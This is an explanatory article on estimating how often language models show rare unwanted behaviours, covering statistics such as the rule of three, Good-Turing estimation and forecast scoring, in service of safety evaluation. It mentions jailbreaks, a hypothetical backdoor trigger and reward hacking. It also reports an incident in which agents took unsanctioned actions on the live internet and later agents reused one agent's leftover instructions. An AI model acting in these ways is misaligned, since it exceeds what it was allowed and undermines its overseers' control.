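# Forecasting rare AI behaviours with unknown triggers, and how far they can be predicted

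## What does it mean to forecast a rare behaviour whose trigger is unknown?

A language model continues a text by drawing one fragment after another from a weighted list of possibilities, so the same question can get different answers. Before releasing a model, developers give it a set of inputs and check the outputs for anything harmful or otherwise unwanted. These tests are tiny compared with the use that follows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day for models in use. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, users send as many messages as a 10,000-question test contains in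 about a third of a second, and a fault that appears once in a million messages appears roughly 2,500 times a day.

A test that finds no failures is weak evidence about rare ones. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of work by Jones and colleagues at the company, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in the real world. Forecasting means using the small number of cases that evaluators can run to estimate what will happen in the large number that they can't, often without knowing what triggers the behaviour.

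### The basic terms

Here, a *behaviour* is anything about an output that a grader can mark as present or absent. The grader may be a person, a program or another model, and its cut-off is part of the definition. For example, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a judge model that scores answers from 0 to 1 and count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. A behaviour is rare if it occurs in such a small share of uses that an ordinary test set will probably miss it.

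The *trigger* is the feature of an input or situation that makes the behaviour likely. Someone may have planted it, or it may be an accident of training, and evaluators may not know what it is. *Observable conditions* are whatever an evaluator can record about a use of the model, including the prompt, the conversation so far, the tools, the task and the model version. If the evaluator has access to the model's internals, they also include its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). An unknown trigger may be among these conditions but unrecognised, or it may be something the evaluator doesn't record.

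The mix of inputs that a model receives is its *input distribution*. ChatGPT's is fairly concentrated. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Jones and colleagues define an input's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. An evaluator can estimate it by giving the model the same input many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. The *base rate* is the average elicitation probability over the whole input distribution. It is how often the behaviour occurs across all uses, and so the chance that it occurs in a use about which nothing else is known.

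A behaviour's base rate therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs, which changes over time. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's usage data that help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of consumer requests between July 2024 and September 2026. If a fault occurred only in those requests, at a fixed rate, its base rate would have fallen by about two-thirds without any change to the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built artificial prompt distributions to measure how often models produce runaway or endlessly repetitive responses. Their estimates varied substantially from one distribution to another, and they warn against reading the figures as rates in deployment.

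### Three sources of rarity

Some behaviours are rare because the model has a small chance of them on almost every input. Angell and colleagues tested something close to this case by sending 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most probable token at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures don't show how often the models would give harmful answers in ordinary use, because every request asked for harm. Olmo also never gave a harmful answer to most of the requests. But a model that refuses a request a hundred times may still have a real chance of complying.

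Other behaviours are close to certain on a few inputs and absent from the rest. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study the extreme case, where models always give the most probable output. The input then determines the output, so the probability of a behaviour is the probability of receiving an input that triggers it. The worry behind such work is catastrophic inputs, which Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines as inputs that lead to behaviour that must never occur in the real world. There are so many possible inputs that a search may never find a catastrophic one, even if it exists.

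Some behaviours are transient, in the sense that they depend on a passing state. The state may be a date. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. It may also be a late point in a long session. If a model misbehaves only after the two-hundredth exchange, no number of single-question tests will reveal it. Or the state may be one version of a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way training rewards a model) that appeared with GPT-5.1. The study also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one version than between that version and the next. Changes to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives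 its models complicate this comparison, so we can't attribute the variation to users alone, but a rate measured in one week may still not hold in another.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Why a behaviour is rare matters to anyone planning a test. In an invented example, models A and B both misbehave once in 100,000 uses. Model A has that chance of misbehaving on every input, while model B always misbehaves on one input in 100,000 and never on the others.

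Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 inputs at random and samples one output for each. Model A passes each trial with probability 0.99999, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The calculation is the same for model B, but there 9.5% is the chance that the sample includes an input that triggers failure. With either model, the evaluator will see no failures about nine times in ten.

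If the evaluator instead draws the 10,000 samples from only 100 inputs, with 100 outputs for each, model A still has a 9.5% chance of showing a failure, because every sample is a fresh draw whichever input it comes from. Model B has about a 0.1% chance, because sampling the same input again adds nothing. Over a billion uses, less than half a day of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, each model fails about 10,000 times.

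One might hope to escape the arithmetic by not sampling at all. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, so an evaluator with access to those numbers can multiply them along a given output and get the exact chance of that output, however small. Jones and colleagues do this for specific harmful sentences in a single pass through the model. For model A it settles the matter almost at once: every input has an elicitation probability of 0.00001, and the evaluator can read it off the very first one. For model B the method returns zero on input after input. Those zeros are correct. They just concern the wrong inputs, and the evaluator would have to check about 69,000 of them to have an even chance of including a bad one. Exact probabilities remove the uncertainty about what a model will do with a given input and leave untouched the uncertainty about which inputs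 it will get. (They also work only where the evaluator can write down the output in advance. The same dangerous instructions can take many wordings, and for those Jones and colleagues had to go back to repeated sampling.)

The difference also matters after release. Model A fails for users at random, and an attacker needs about 100,000 attempts on average to cause a failure. Model B fails only for people who send the bad inputs. An attacker who learns one of these inputs can cause the failure at will, though developers can also block any such input they discover.

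Real models lie somewhere between A and B. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording could shift the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They estimated that one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes drew a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, about once in a million samples. The worst of its 25 rewordings drew one 19% of the time. So one input's elicitation probability is a poor guide to that of even very similar inputs. But a forecaster can use gradations like these, which the invented model B lacks.

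### Four questions a forecast may answer

*How often will the behaviour occur?* The answer is the base rate, which the evaluator can estimate without knowing the trigger. A random sample from the input distribution contains every trigger in proportion to how often users send it, whether or not anyone recognises it. The sample must be large enough and must come from the distribution in question. If the trigger is the year 2032, for example, a sample of today's conversations will not contain it, however large the sample is. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI measured calculator hacking at 35.2 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4. They could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour at an incidence of about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. The rates for Models A and B would both be below that threshold.

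Jones and colleagues measure how bad the worst case is by the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among a given number of inputs. Their Gumbel-tail method extrapolates this risk from the most dangerous inputs in a small test. They also use two related quantities that help distinguish the cases. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and *aggregate risk* is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once over a given number of uses. The two invented models compare as follows.

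| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst-query risk among 10,000 inputs | 1 in 100,000 | usually 0; 1 if a bad input is among them (9.5% chance) |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk over 10,000 uses | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Model A has no bad input, but its aggregate risk still climbs towards certainty as uses accumulate. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even though no individual query had a high elicitation probability. Aggregate risk is different from the expected number of failures. At a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, Angell and colleagues rightly expect one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

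"How bad" can also refer to the severity of the output. Eshra and colleagues grade responses on a scale, such as the number of fragments a runaway answer contains, and ask how likely a response is to reach a given point on it. A forecast of the worst case should specify which sense it uses, since an input that reliably produces a trivial fault has a high worst-query risk but does little damage.

*On which inputs will the behaviour happen?* This question has no answer for model A, but for model B it is the only one worth answering. *PosteriorBench* (2026) treats it as a sampling problem, in which a method is given a model and a behaviour and must produce transcripts that show the behaviour and that the model would be likely to generate. The second requirement matters because contrived transcripts would reveal little about the situations in which the behaviour will arise. None of the earlier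 training methods the paper compares beats a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has collected genuine examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. But this baseline can't be used for the rarest behaviours, because nobody has any examples of them to train on.

A forecaster may need to give the probability that the behaviour will happen in one particular use, given that use's observable conditions. With model A, the best possible answer is always 1 in 100,000, and no further research will improve it. With model B, someone who knows the trigger can answer 0 or 1 and always be right, while someone who doesn't must also answer 1 in 100,000. That answer reflects the forecaster's ignorance, which better observation can reduce, whereas the same answer for model A reflects chance in the model itself. An evaluator who has seen only a low overall rate can't tell which kind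 of model they have.

A method that does well on one of these questions may be no help with another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes its own approach, which estimates the probability of an individual rare event, from that of Jones and colleagues, which forecasts when failures will emerge at scale. The paper proposes that estimates of individual probabilities could serve as inputs to such forecasts.

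### How forecasting differs from red-teaming and monitoring

Red-teaming is the deliberate search, by people or automated methods, for inputs that make a model fail. It looks for examples of failure, whereas a forecast estimates the probability of failure. A red team that finds one of model B's bad inputs learns where and how the model fails, but not how often users will send that input. Eshra and colleagues make this point about automated red-teaming, which concentrates on prompts that make the model fail and so loses track of how common those prompts are. Jones and colleagues add that the search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

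Forecasting can also be applied to the search for a trigger. The Alignment Research Center proposes treating a red team as a process that produces inputs and estimating how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one. A team that has found nothing may still have had a small chance of success, and we can try to estimate that chance. It is less clear whether anyone can estimate it well without a single example. The group reports that its methods have not yet surpassed importance-sampling baselines, which sample from an altered distribution where the event is common and then correct for the change.

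Monitoring means detecting a behaviour as it happens in live use. Because a monitor judges outputs or conversations that already exist, it can catch a behaviour that no forecaster foresaw, provided its graders recognise it. That may be too late if a single occurrence would cause irreversible harm. Monitoring also gives forecasters the outcomes they need to check their predictions. Williams and colleagues freeze their graders before release and run them on real traffic afterwards to compare the predicted rate with the actual one. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecast itself during deployment, by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and using it to estimate how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk.

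## What does a test with no failures tell us?

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may well be higher, as it is for the invented models A and B. The tests still set an upper limit on the true rate, because they are evidence against any rate that would make 10,000 passes in a row very unlikely.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, so one result doesn't change the chances of the next. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians stop believing in luck when its probability falls below 5%. The highest failure rate that survives a clean test is then the value of p that solves

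(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in n, which is known as the rule of three.

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A model with a million uses a day could therefore fail up to 300 times a day without contradicting the test. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, an evaluator needs about 30 million clean tests. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, that rate would still allow 250 failures a day. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

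The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would end with no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. To claim that, we would also have to state how likely we thought different rates were before the test.

### Aircraft and cars

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. A common requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

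*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a similar requirement. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

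Butler and Finelli also asked whether repairing faults along the way would help. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. This objection is stronger for language models, because retraining a model after a failure can change its behaviour on any input, so the earlier clean tests were, strictly, tests of a different model.

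Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the rate takes far longer than bounding it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, whatever the rate, which for road deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator needs nearly 10 million outputs to estimate the rate of a one-in-100,000 behaviour to within 20%.

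Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in the laboratory. Language models receive inputs very quickly in service, so the exception doesn't cover them. But each test can be very cheap. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, puts the cost of generating and grading 11,250 short answers at about $0.95. At that price, 30 million tests would cost about $2,500. The evaluator would also need 30 million inputs that resemble real use, which are much harder to get, and a grader that almost never makes a mistake. For agents that work for hours on a single task, each test is expensive.

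### How prior beliefs change the answer

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from the observer's belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. Counted in uses instead of hours, their formula gives the chance that the next m uses will all be clean, after n clean tests, as

((b + n) / (b + n + m))ᵃ

where a and b describe the prior belief. For an observer who claims complete ignorance, they reduce this to n/(n + m). After 10,000 clean tests, such an observer should give even odds that the next 10,000 uses will be clean, and odds of about 1% for the next million. The ignorant observer also arrives at the rule of three, this time as a genuine 95% probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

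An observer with a stronger prior gets a more reassuring answer, but the reassurance comes mostly from the prior, not the test. If a is 1, b works like a count of tests the model has already passed. Before any testing, someone who sets b to a million gives even odds that the next million uses will all be clean. After 10,000 clean tests, they give even odds for the next 1,010,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar case, in which the requirement is a median of a million hours to failure but the testers can test for only a thousand hours. An observer can then conclude that the system meets the requirement only if they already believed it did before the test.

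An evaluator's prior can also include a suspicion that a model has a hidden trigger. Suppose the evaluator gives a 50% chance that the model has a trigger that causes failures in 1 in 100,000 uses, and a 50% chance that it has none. A model with the trigger would pass 10,000 random tests 90% of the time, so a clean result lowers the probability of a trigger only from 50% to 47.5%. If the suspected failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the same result would lower the probability to less than 1 in 20,000.

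A developer's record with earlier models is also weak support for a reassuring prior, as Littlewood and Strigini show. If a method has succeeded in all n past applications, and we start out ignorant of its success rate, we should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models in a row would leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. For example, a good record with previous models would not have predicted calculator hacking, which OpenAI found had appeared with GPT-5.1.

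Still, developers know more about a system than its test results. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's accident-free miles. The contributor argues that nobody would build a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. This seems right to me about engineering, though for language models the precautions are newer and their effects less well understood. The contributor also accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

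### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A test that finds failures gives some information about the ones it missed. While breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a way to extract this information, according to his colleague I. J. Good (cited in *STADS*, 2018). An evaluator sorts the outputs into kinds, counts the kinds that occur exactly once, and divides by the number of outputs. The result, the Good-Turing estimate, approximates the probability that the next output will be of a kind not yet seen.

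Suppose 10,000 outputs include 60 failures of eight kinds, three of which occur once each. If we count all the ordinary outputs as one further kind, the estimated chance that the next output is of a new kind is 3 in 10,000. The estimate comes from setting aside each output in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the rest. The kind is missing exactly when it occurs only once, so 3 of the 10,000 outputs would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

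The estimate is too imprecise to certify that unseen failures are very rare. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states that, with N independent samples, its error exceeds 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N) with probability at most γ. For 10,000 samples and a γ of 5%, that margin is about 5 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/N, or a typical error of 0.8 percentage points at the same sample size. Both margins are far larger than 3 in 10,000, but they cover the worst-case distributions, and the estimate may be much more accurate on others.

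If there are no failures and every ordinary output counts as the same kind, the Good-Turing estimate is zero and of no use. Software testers have a way round this in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds automatically generated inputs to the software under test. *STADS* treats the different behaviours these inputs trigger, such as paths through the code, as species that an ecologist might discover. If nothing has crashed so far, a crash would be a new species, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't exceed the chance of discovering any new species, harmless ones included. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends the calculation to predict how far the chance of discovering a new species will fall if the fuzzer keeps running.

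*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies a version of the estimate to arbitrary facts, adjusted for cases where the correct response is to abstain. Applying it to red-teaming would be harder because someone has to decide when two harmful answers are of the same kind, whereas a program's paths are well defined. If the categories are very fine, almost every answer is unique and the estimate approaches 1. Broad categories can cause a new danger to be counted as a familiar one. The estimate also requires a random sample, and a red team's results are not one.

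### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, and failures by AI agents can be far from independent. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stopped a cybersecurity evaluation after discovering that agents had taken unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 122 runs with seven models, and all 19 occurred in just 10 of those runs.

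The average of 0.16 actions per run is the right figure for predicting the total number of actions in a similar set of runs. But estimating the chance that a run goes wrong requires counting the runs with at least one action, which were only 8% of the total. If the 19 actions had occurred independently, about 14% of runs would have contained at least one.

Even the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours that arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. Pooling the models also hides differences between them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and accounted for nine of the 10 with such actions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in 35 and accounted for the other one. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44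 runs between them. This gives a 95% upper bound of 6.6% on their rate, but only if those runs were independent and the five models were equally prone to such actions. None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had allowed open internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse.

Clustering weakens a clean test in the same way. If n outputs come in groups of m, such as m outputs from each session, a standard correction replaces n by

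n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same group. Take 10,000 clean outputs from 100 sessions of 100 outputs each. With ρ at 0.1, they are worth about 917 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 1,000. With ρ at 1, they are worth only 100. The evaluator has to get ρ from somewhere else, because a test without failures can't reveal whether failures cluster.

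### Graders that make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the grader is perfect. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of true failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs (its false-positive rate). If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a million outputs contain 10 failures. The grader flags nine of them, along with about 1,000 acceptable outputs. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, and the apparent failure rate is about 100 times the true one.

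If the evaluator knows both error rates, there is a correction. Write r for the true failure rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. The share of outputs that the grader flags, q, is made up of true and false detections:

q = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Rearranging gives

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 0.00100899, and the formula returns exactly 1 in 100,000. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f causes a large error in the result. If the evaluator believes that f is 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate is 12 times too high. If they believe it is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. Chance alone can hide the true detections, because the number of false flags in a million outputs typically varies by about 32 either way, and only nine true detections are expected. Measuring f to within one in a million would take about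 a billion acceptable outputs with verified labels. The correction also fails if the grader's error rates on real traffic differ from those on the examples used to measure them.

When failures are this rare, it is better for people to check every flagged output. Reading about 1,000 outputs would remove the false positives and leave nine confirmed failures, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 recovers the original 10. However, sensitivity is difficult to estimate without examples of the behaviour. The upper bound from a clean test also depends on sensitivity, becoming 3/(n × s), where n is the number of tests and s is the sensitivity. If a grader catches only one failure in ten, 10,000 clean tests give the same bound as 1,000 with a perfect grader. If it can't recognise a new kind of failure at all, the test sets no limit on how often that failure occurs.

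### What counts as a failure

Even a consistent grader needs a definition of failure, and Broadwater's experiment shows how much that definition affects the projected failure rate. He took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, and sampled 100 answers to each from several models, with sampling randomness set to its minimum. Another model sorted the answers into categories. He then projected the number of failures per 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure, for small models from Google (Gemma 3N E4B) and OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20B).

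| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Harmful content, no clear refusal or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Counting unclear refusals as failures more than triples Gemma's total and barely changes GPT-OSS's. Counting gibberish greatly increases GPT-OSS's total, with little effect on Gemma's. Gemma has more failures under every definition, by a factor that ranges from about 2.5 to more than 11. A conventional test with three answers per prompt had given the two models nearly identical safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989.

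The middle category is also the most debatable. Broadwater tells the judge model to require an explicit refusal of any request with harmful intent, so an ethical or academic discussion counts as a failure even if it gives no dangerous help. He reviewed 100 of the judgments by hand and recommends a further audit of this boundary, because the failure rates are especially sensitive to it.

Broadwater found that his estimates stabilised after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but this is evidence only about his 90 prompts. We would learn little about a 91st prompt from more answers to the same 90, for the same reason that sampling one input repeatedly doesn't expose model B. The projections per 100,000 queries likewise apply only to queries like those in the benchmark.

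## How is the skill of a rare-event forecast measured?

An upper bound from a clean test is hard to get wrong because it allows every rate below it. A forecast of a specific rate can more easily be wrong, and someone then has to judge by how much. The obvious ways to judge this fail badly for rare events, as meteorologists learned in 1884.

### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental tornado forecasting programme. According to Murphy's later account, Finley claimed an accuracy above 95%, which drew immediate attention. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the counts.

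| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). But Gilbert, a critic writing in the same year, noticed that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Stephenson still uses this comparison to introduce the subject. Accuracy counts each of the 2,680 easy cases, in which Finley correctly forecast no tornado, as much as each tornado he correctly forecast.

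Other measures focus on the tornadoes. The *hit rate* is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, here 28 of 51, or 55%. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that were not followed by an event, here 72 of 100. It is easy to confuse with the *false-alarm rate*, the share of non-events for which the forecaster issued a warning, which was only 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%.

A *skill score* compares a forecast with a simple reference forecast:

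skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A skill score gives 1 to a perfect forecast and 0 to one that is only as good as the reference. Measured by accuracy, Finley's skill is −0.86 if the reference is "never" and 0.36 if it is someone who issues 100 warnings at random, so a claim that a forecast has skill means little until we know the reference. The Peirce skill score, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, gives Finley 0.52 and both "never" and "always" 0.

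Some of these measures also need a count of non-events, and there may not be one. Glahn (2005) points out that nobody knows the number of correct negatives for tornado warnings. For a language model, that number depends on whether the evaluator counts answers, conversations or sessions, and a finer unit raises the measured accuracy even though the forecasts haven't changed.

### Why scores shrink as events get rarer

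Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, compared 6,266 rainfall measurements from Eskdalemuir in Scotland with the corresponding forecasts, and kept raising the amount of rain that counted as an event. The hit rate and false-alarm rate fell towards zero, while the odds ratio, another common measure, rose towards infinity. As events become rarer, these scores approach the same trivial values whether the forecasts are good or bad.

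Suppose an event occurs in a share p of n cases and a forecaster issues warnings at random for the same share. The expected number of hits is np². With a million cases and a p of 1 in 1,000, that is one hit from 1,000 warnings. As p falls, skilled forecasters' hits decrease more slowly than this, but usually still faster than the number of events, so their hit rate also falls.

Ferro and Stephenson's remedy is to measure how fast performance decays. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, their extremal dependence index is

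EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

Random warnings have equal H and F, which gives 0, and a forecast that catches every event gets 1. Suppose that a forecaster has an H of 10% and an F of 1% for one kind of event, and an H of 1% and an F of 0.01% for a much rarer kind. The Peirce score drops from 0.09 to 0.01, but the EDI is one-third in both cases. Finley's EDI is 0.72. A symmetric version, SEDI, adds terms for 1 − F and 1 − H, so that swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" leaves the score unchanged:

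SEDI = (ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)) / (ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H))

Both indices depend only on H and F, so they don't depend on how many events happened to occur. In an example from Ferro and Stephenson, an earlier index fell from 0.59 to 0.34 for a system with an H of 55% and an F of 5%, only because events became three times as common. The system's EDI would have stayed at 0.67.

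But a score that doesn't depend on the base rate can't show whether a warning is worth acting on. The grader in the earlier example caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable outputs, which gives it an EDI of 0.97. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, fewer than 1% of its flags were correct.

### Scoring probabilities

All these measures require yes-or-no forecasts. The honest probability of a rare behaviour is almost always far below 50%, so a forecaster forced to choose will almost always say "no". Stephenson recommends issuing probabilities instead, which decision-makers can turn into warnings at whatever threshold suits them.

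Write f for the forecast probability, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The two standard scores are penalties, so lower is better:

Brier score = (f − o)²

log score = −ln f if the event occurs, −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't

An evaluator averages either score over all cases. Both scores are *proper*, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Absolute error, |f − o|, isn't proper. If the true probability is 10%, its expected value is 0.1 × (1 − f) + 0.9 × f, which is smallest when f is 0. Forecasters scored this way do best by forecasting 0 for every event they think is less than 50% likely. The *Brier skill score* is 1 − (Brier score / reference Brier score).

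A score can be proper without being informative. Suppose that a million uses contain 100 failures, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A selective forecaster gives a 1% probability to 5,000 suspicious uses, which contain 50 of the failures, and about 0.005% to the rest, which contain the other 50. The table compares this forecaster with three who each give the same answer for every use.

| Forecast | Total Brier score | Total log score |
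|---|---|---|
| Never | 100.00 | infinite |
| 1 in a million, every time | 100.00 | 1,383 |
| 1 in 10,000, every time | 99.99 | 1,021 |
| Selective | 99.50 | 825 |

The selective forecaster narrows half the failures down to 0.5% of uses, yet its Brier skill score against the base rate is only 0.5%. The same calculation with the log score gives 19%. A hundredfold underestimate also barely changes the Brier score, because the squared error is almost the same for a forecast of 1 in a million as for one of 1 in 10,000.

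A forecast of "never" has a perfect log score until the first failure, when its score becomes infinitely bad. In this example, about 90% of 1,000-use runs would have no failures, and in those runs "never" would beat every honest forecast. A short trial can therefore favour the worst forecaster under either score.

An evaluator can also forecast zero by accident, by using the observed failure rate from a test with no failures. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1) when K of N outputs are failures. Ten thousand outputs with no failures then give a forecast of about 5 in 100,000.

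### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the behaviour occurs in about 1% of the cases given a probability of 1%, in about 10% of those given 10%, and so on. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that end differently. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated but has no discrimination. One who gives 90% to every case where the behaviour occurs and 80% to every other case discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated.

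Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. Past outcomes would show that the behaviour always followed a forecast of "90%" and never followed one of "80%", and an evaluator could relabel those forecasts as 100% and zero. Relabelling cannot add information that the forecasts lack. For the invented model A, no such information exists, whereas someone who knows model B's trigger can discriminate perfectly. A low skill score may therefore reflect either a poor forecaster or a behaviour that nobody could predict case by case.

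### Judging forecasts only by the disasters

People tend to ask about forecasts after something has gone wrong. After an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) mentions the case when discussing a general problem, which is that always predicting disaster is a good strategy if forecasts are evaluated only after disasters.

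They demonstrate this with a simulation in which the quantity to predict is the sum of a part that can be known in advance and random noise. A perfect forecaster knows the first part, an uninformed one always predicts the long-run average, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 times the quantity's standard deviation to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
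|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. The log score shows the same reversal, so using a proper score doesn't help when cases are selected by their outcomes. The effect fades when the predictable part is large compared with the noise, but for rare behaviours with unknown triggers it is small.

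Selection by outcome also makes honest forecasts look wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether its forecast was any good. On such days even a calibrated forecast will look too low. Similarly, if a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 uses a 1% chance of failure, about ten will fail, and anyone who reviews only those ten will see that the forecaster gave a low probability every time.

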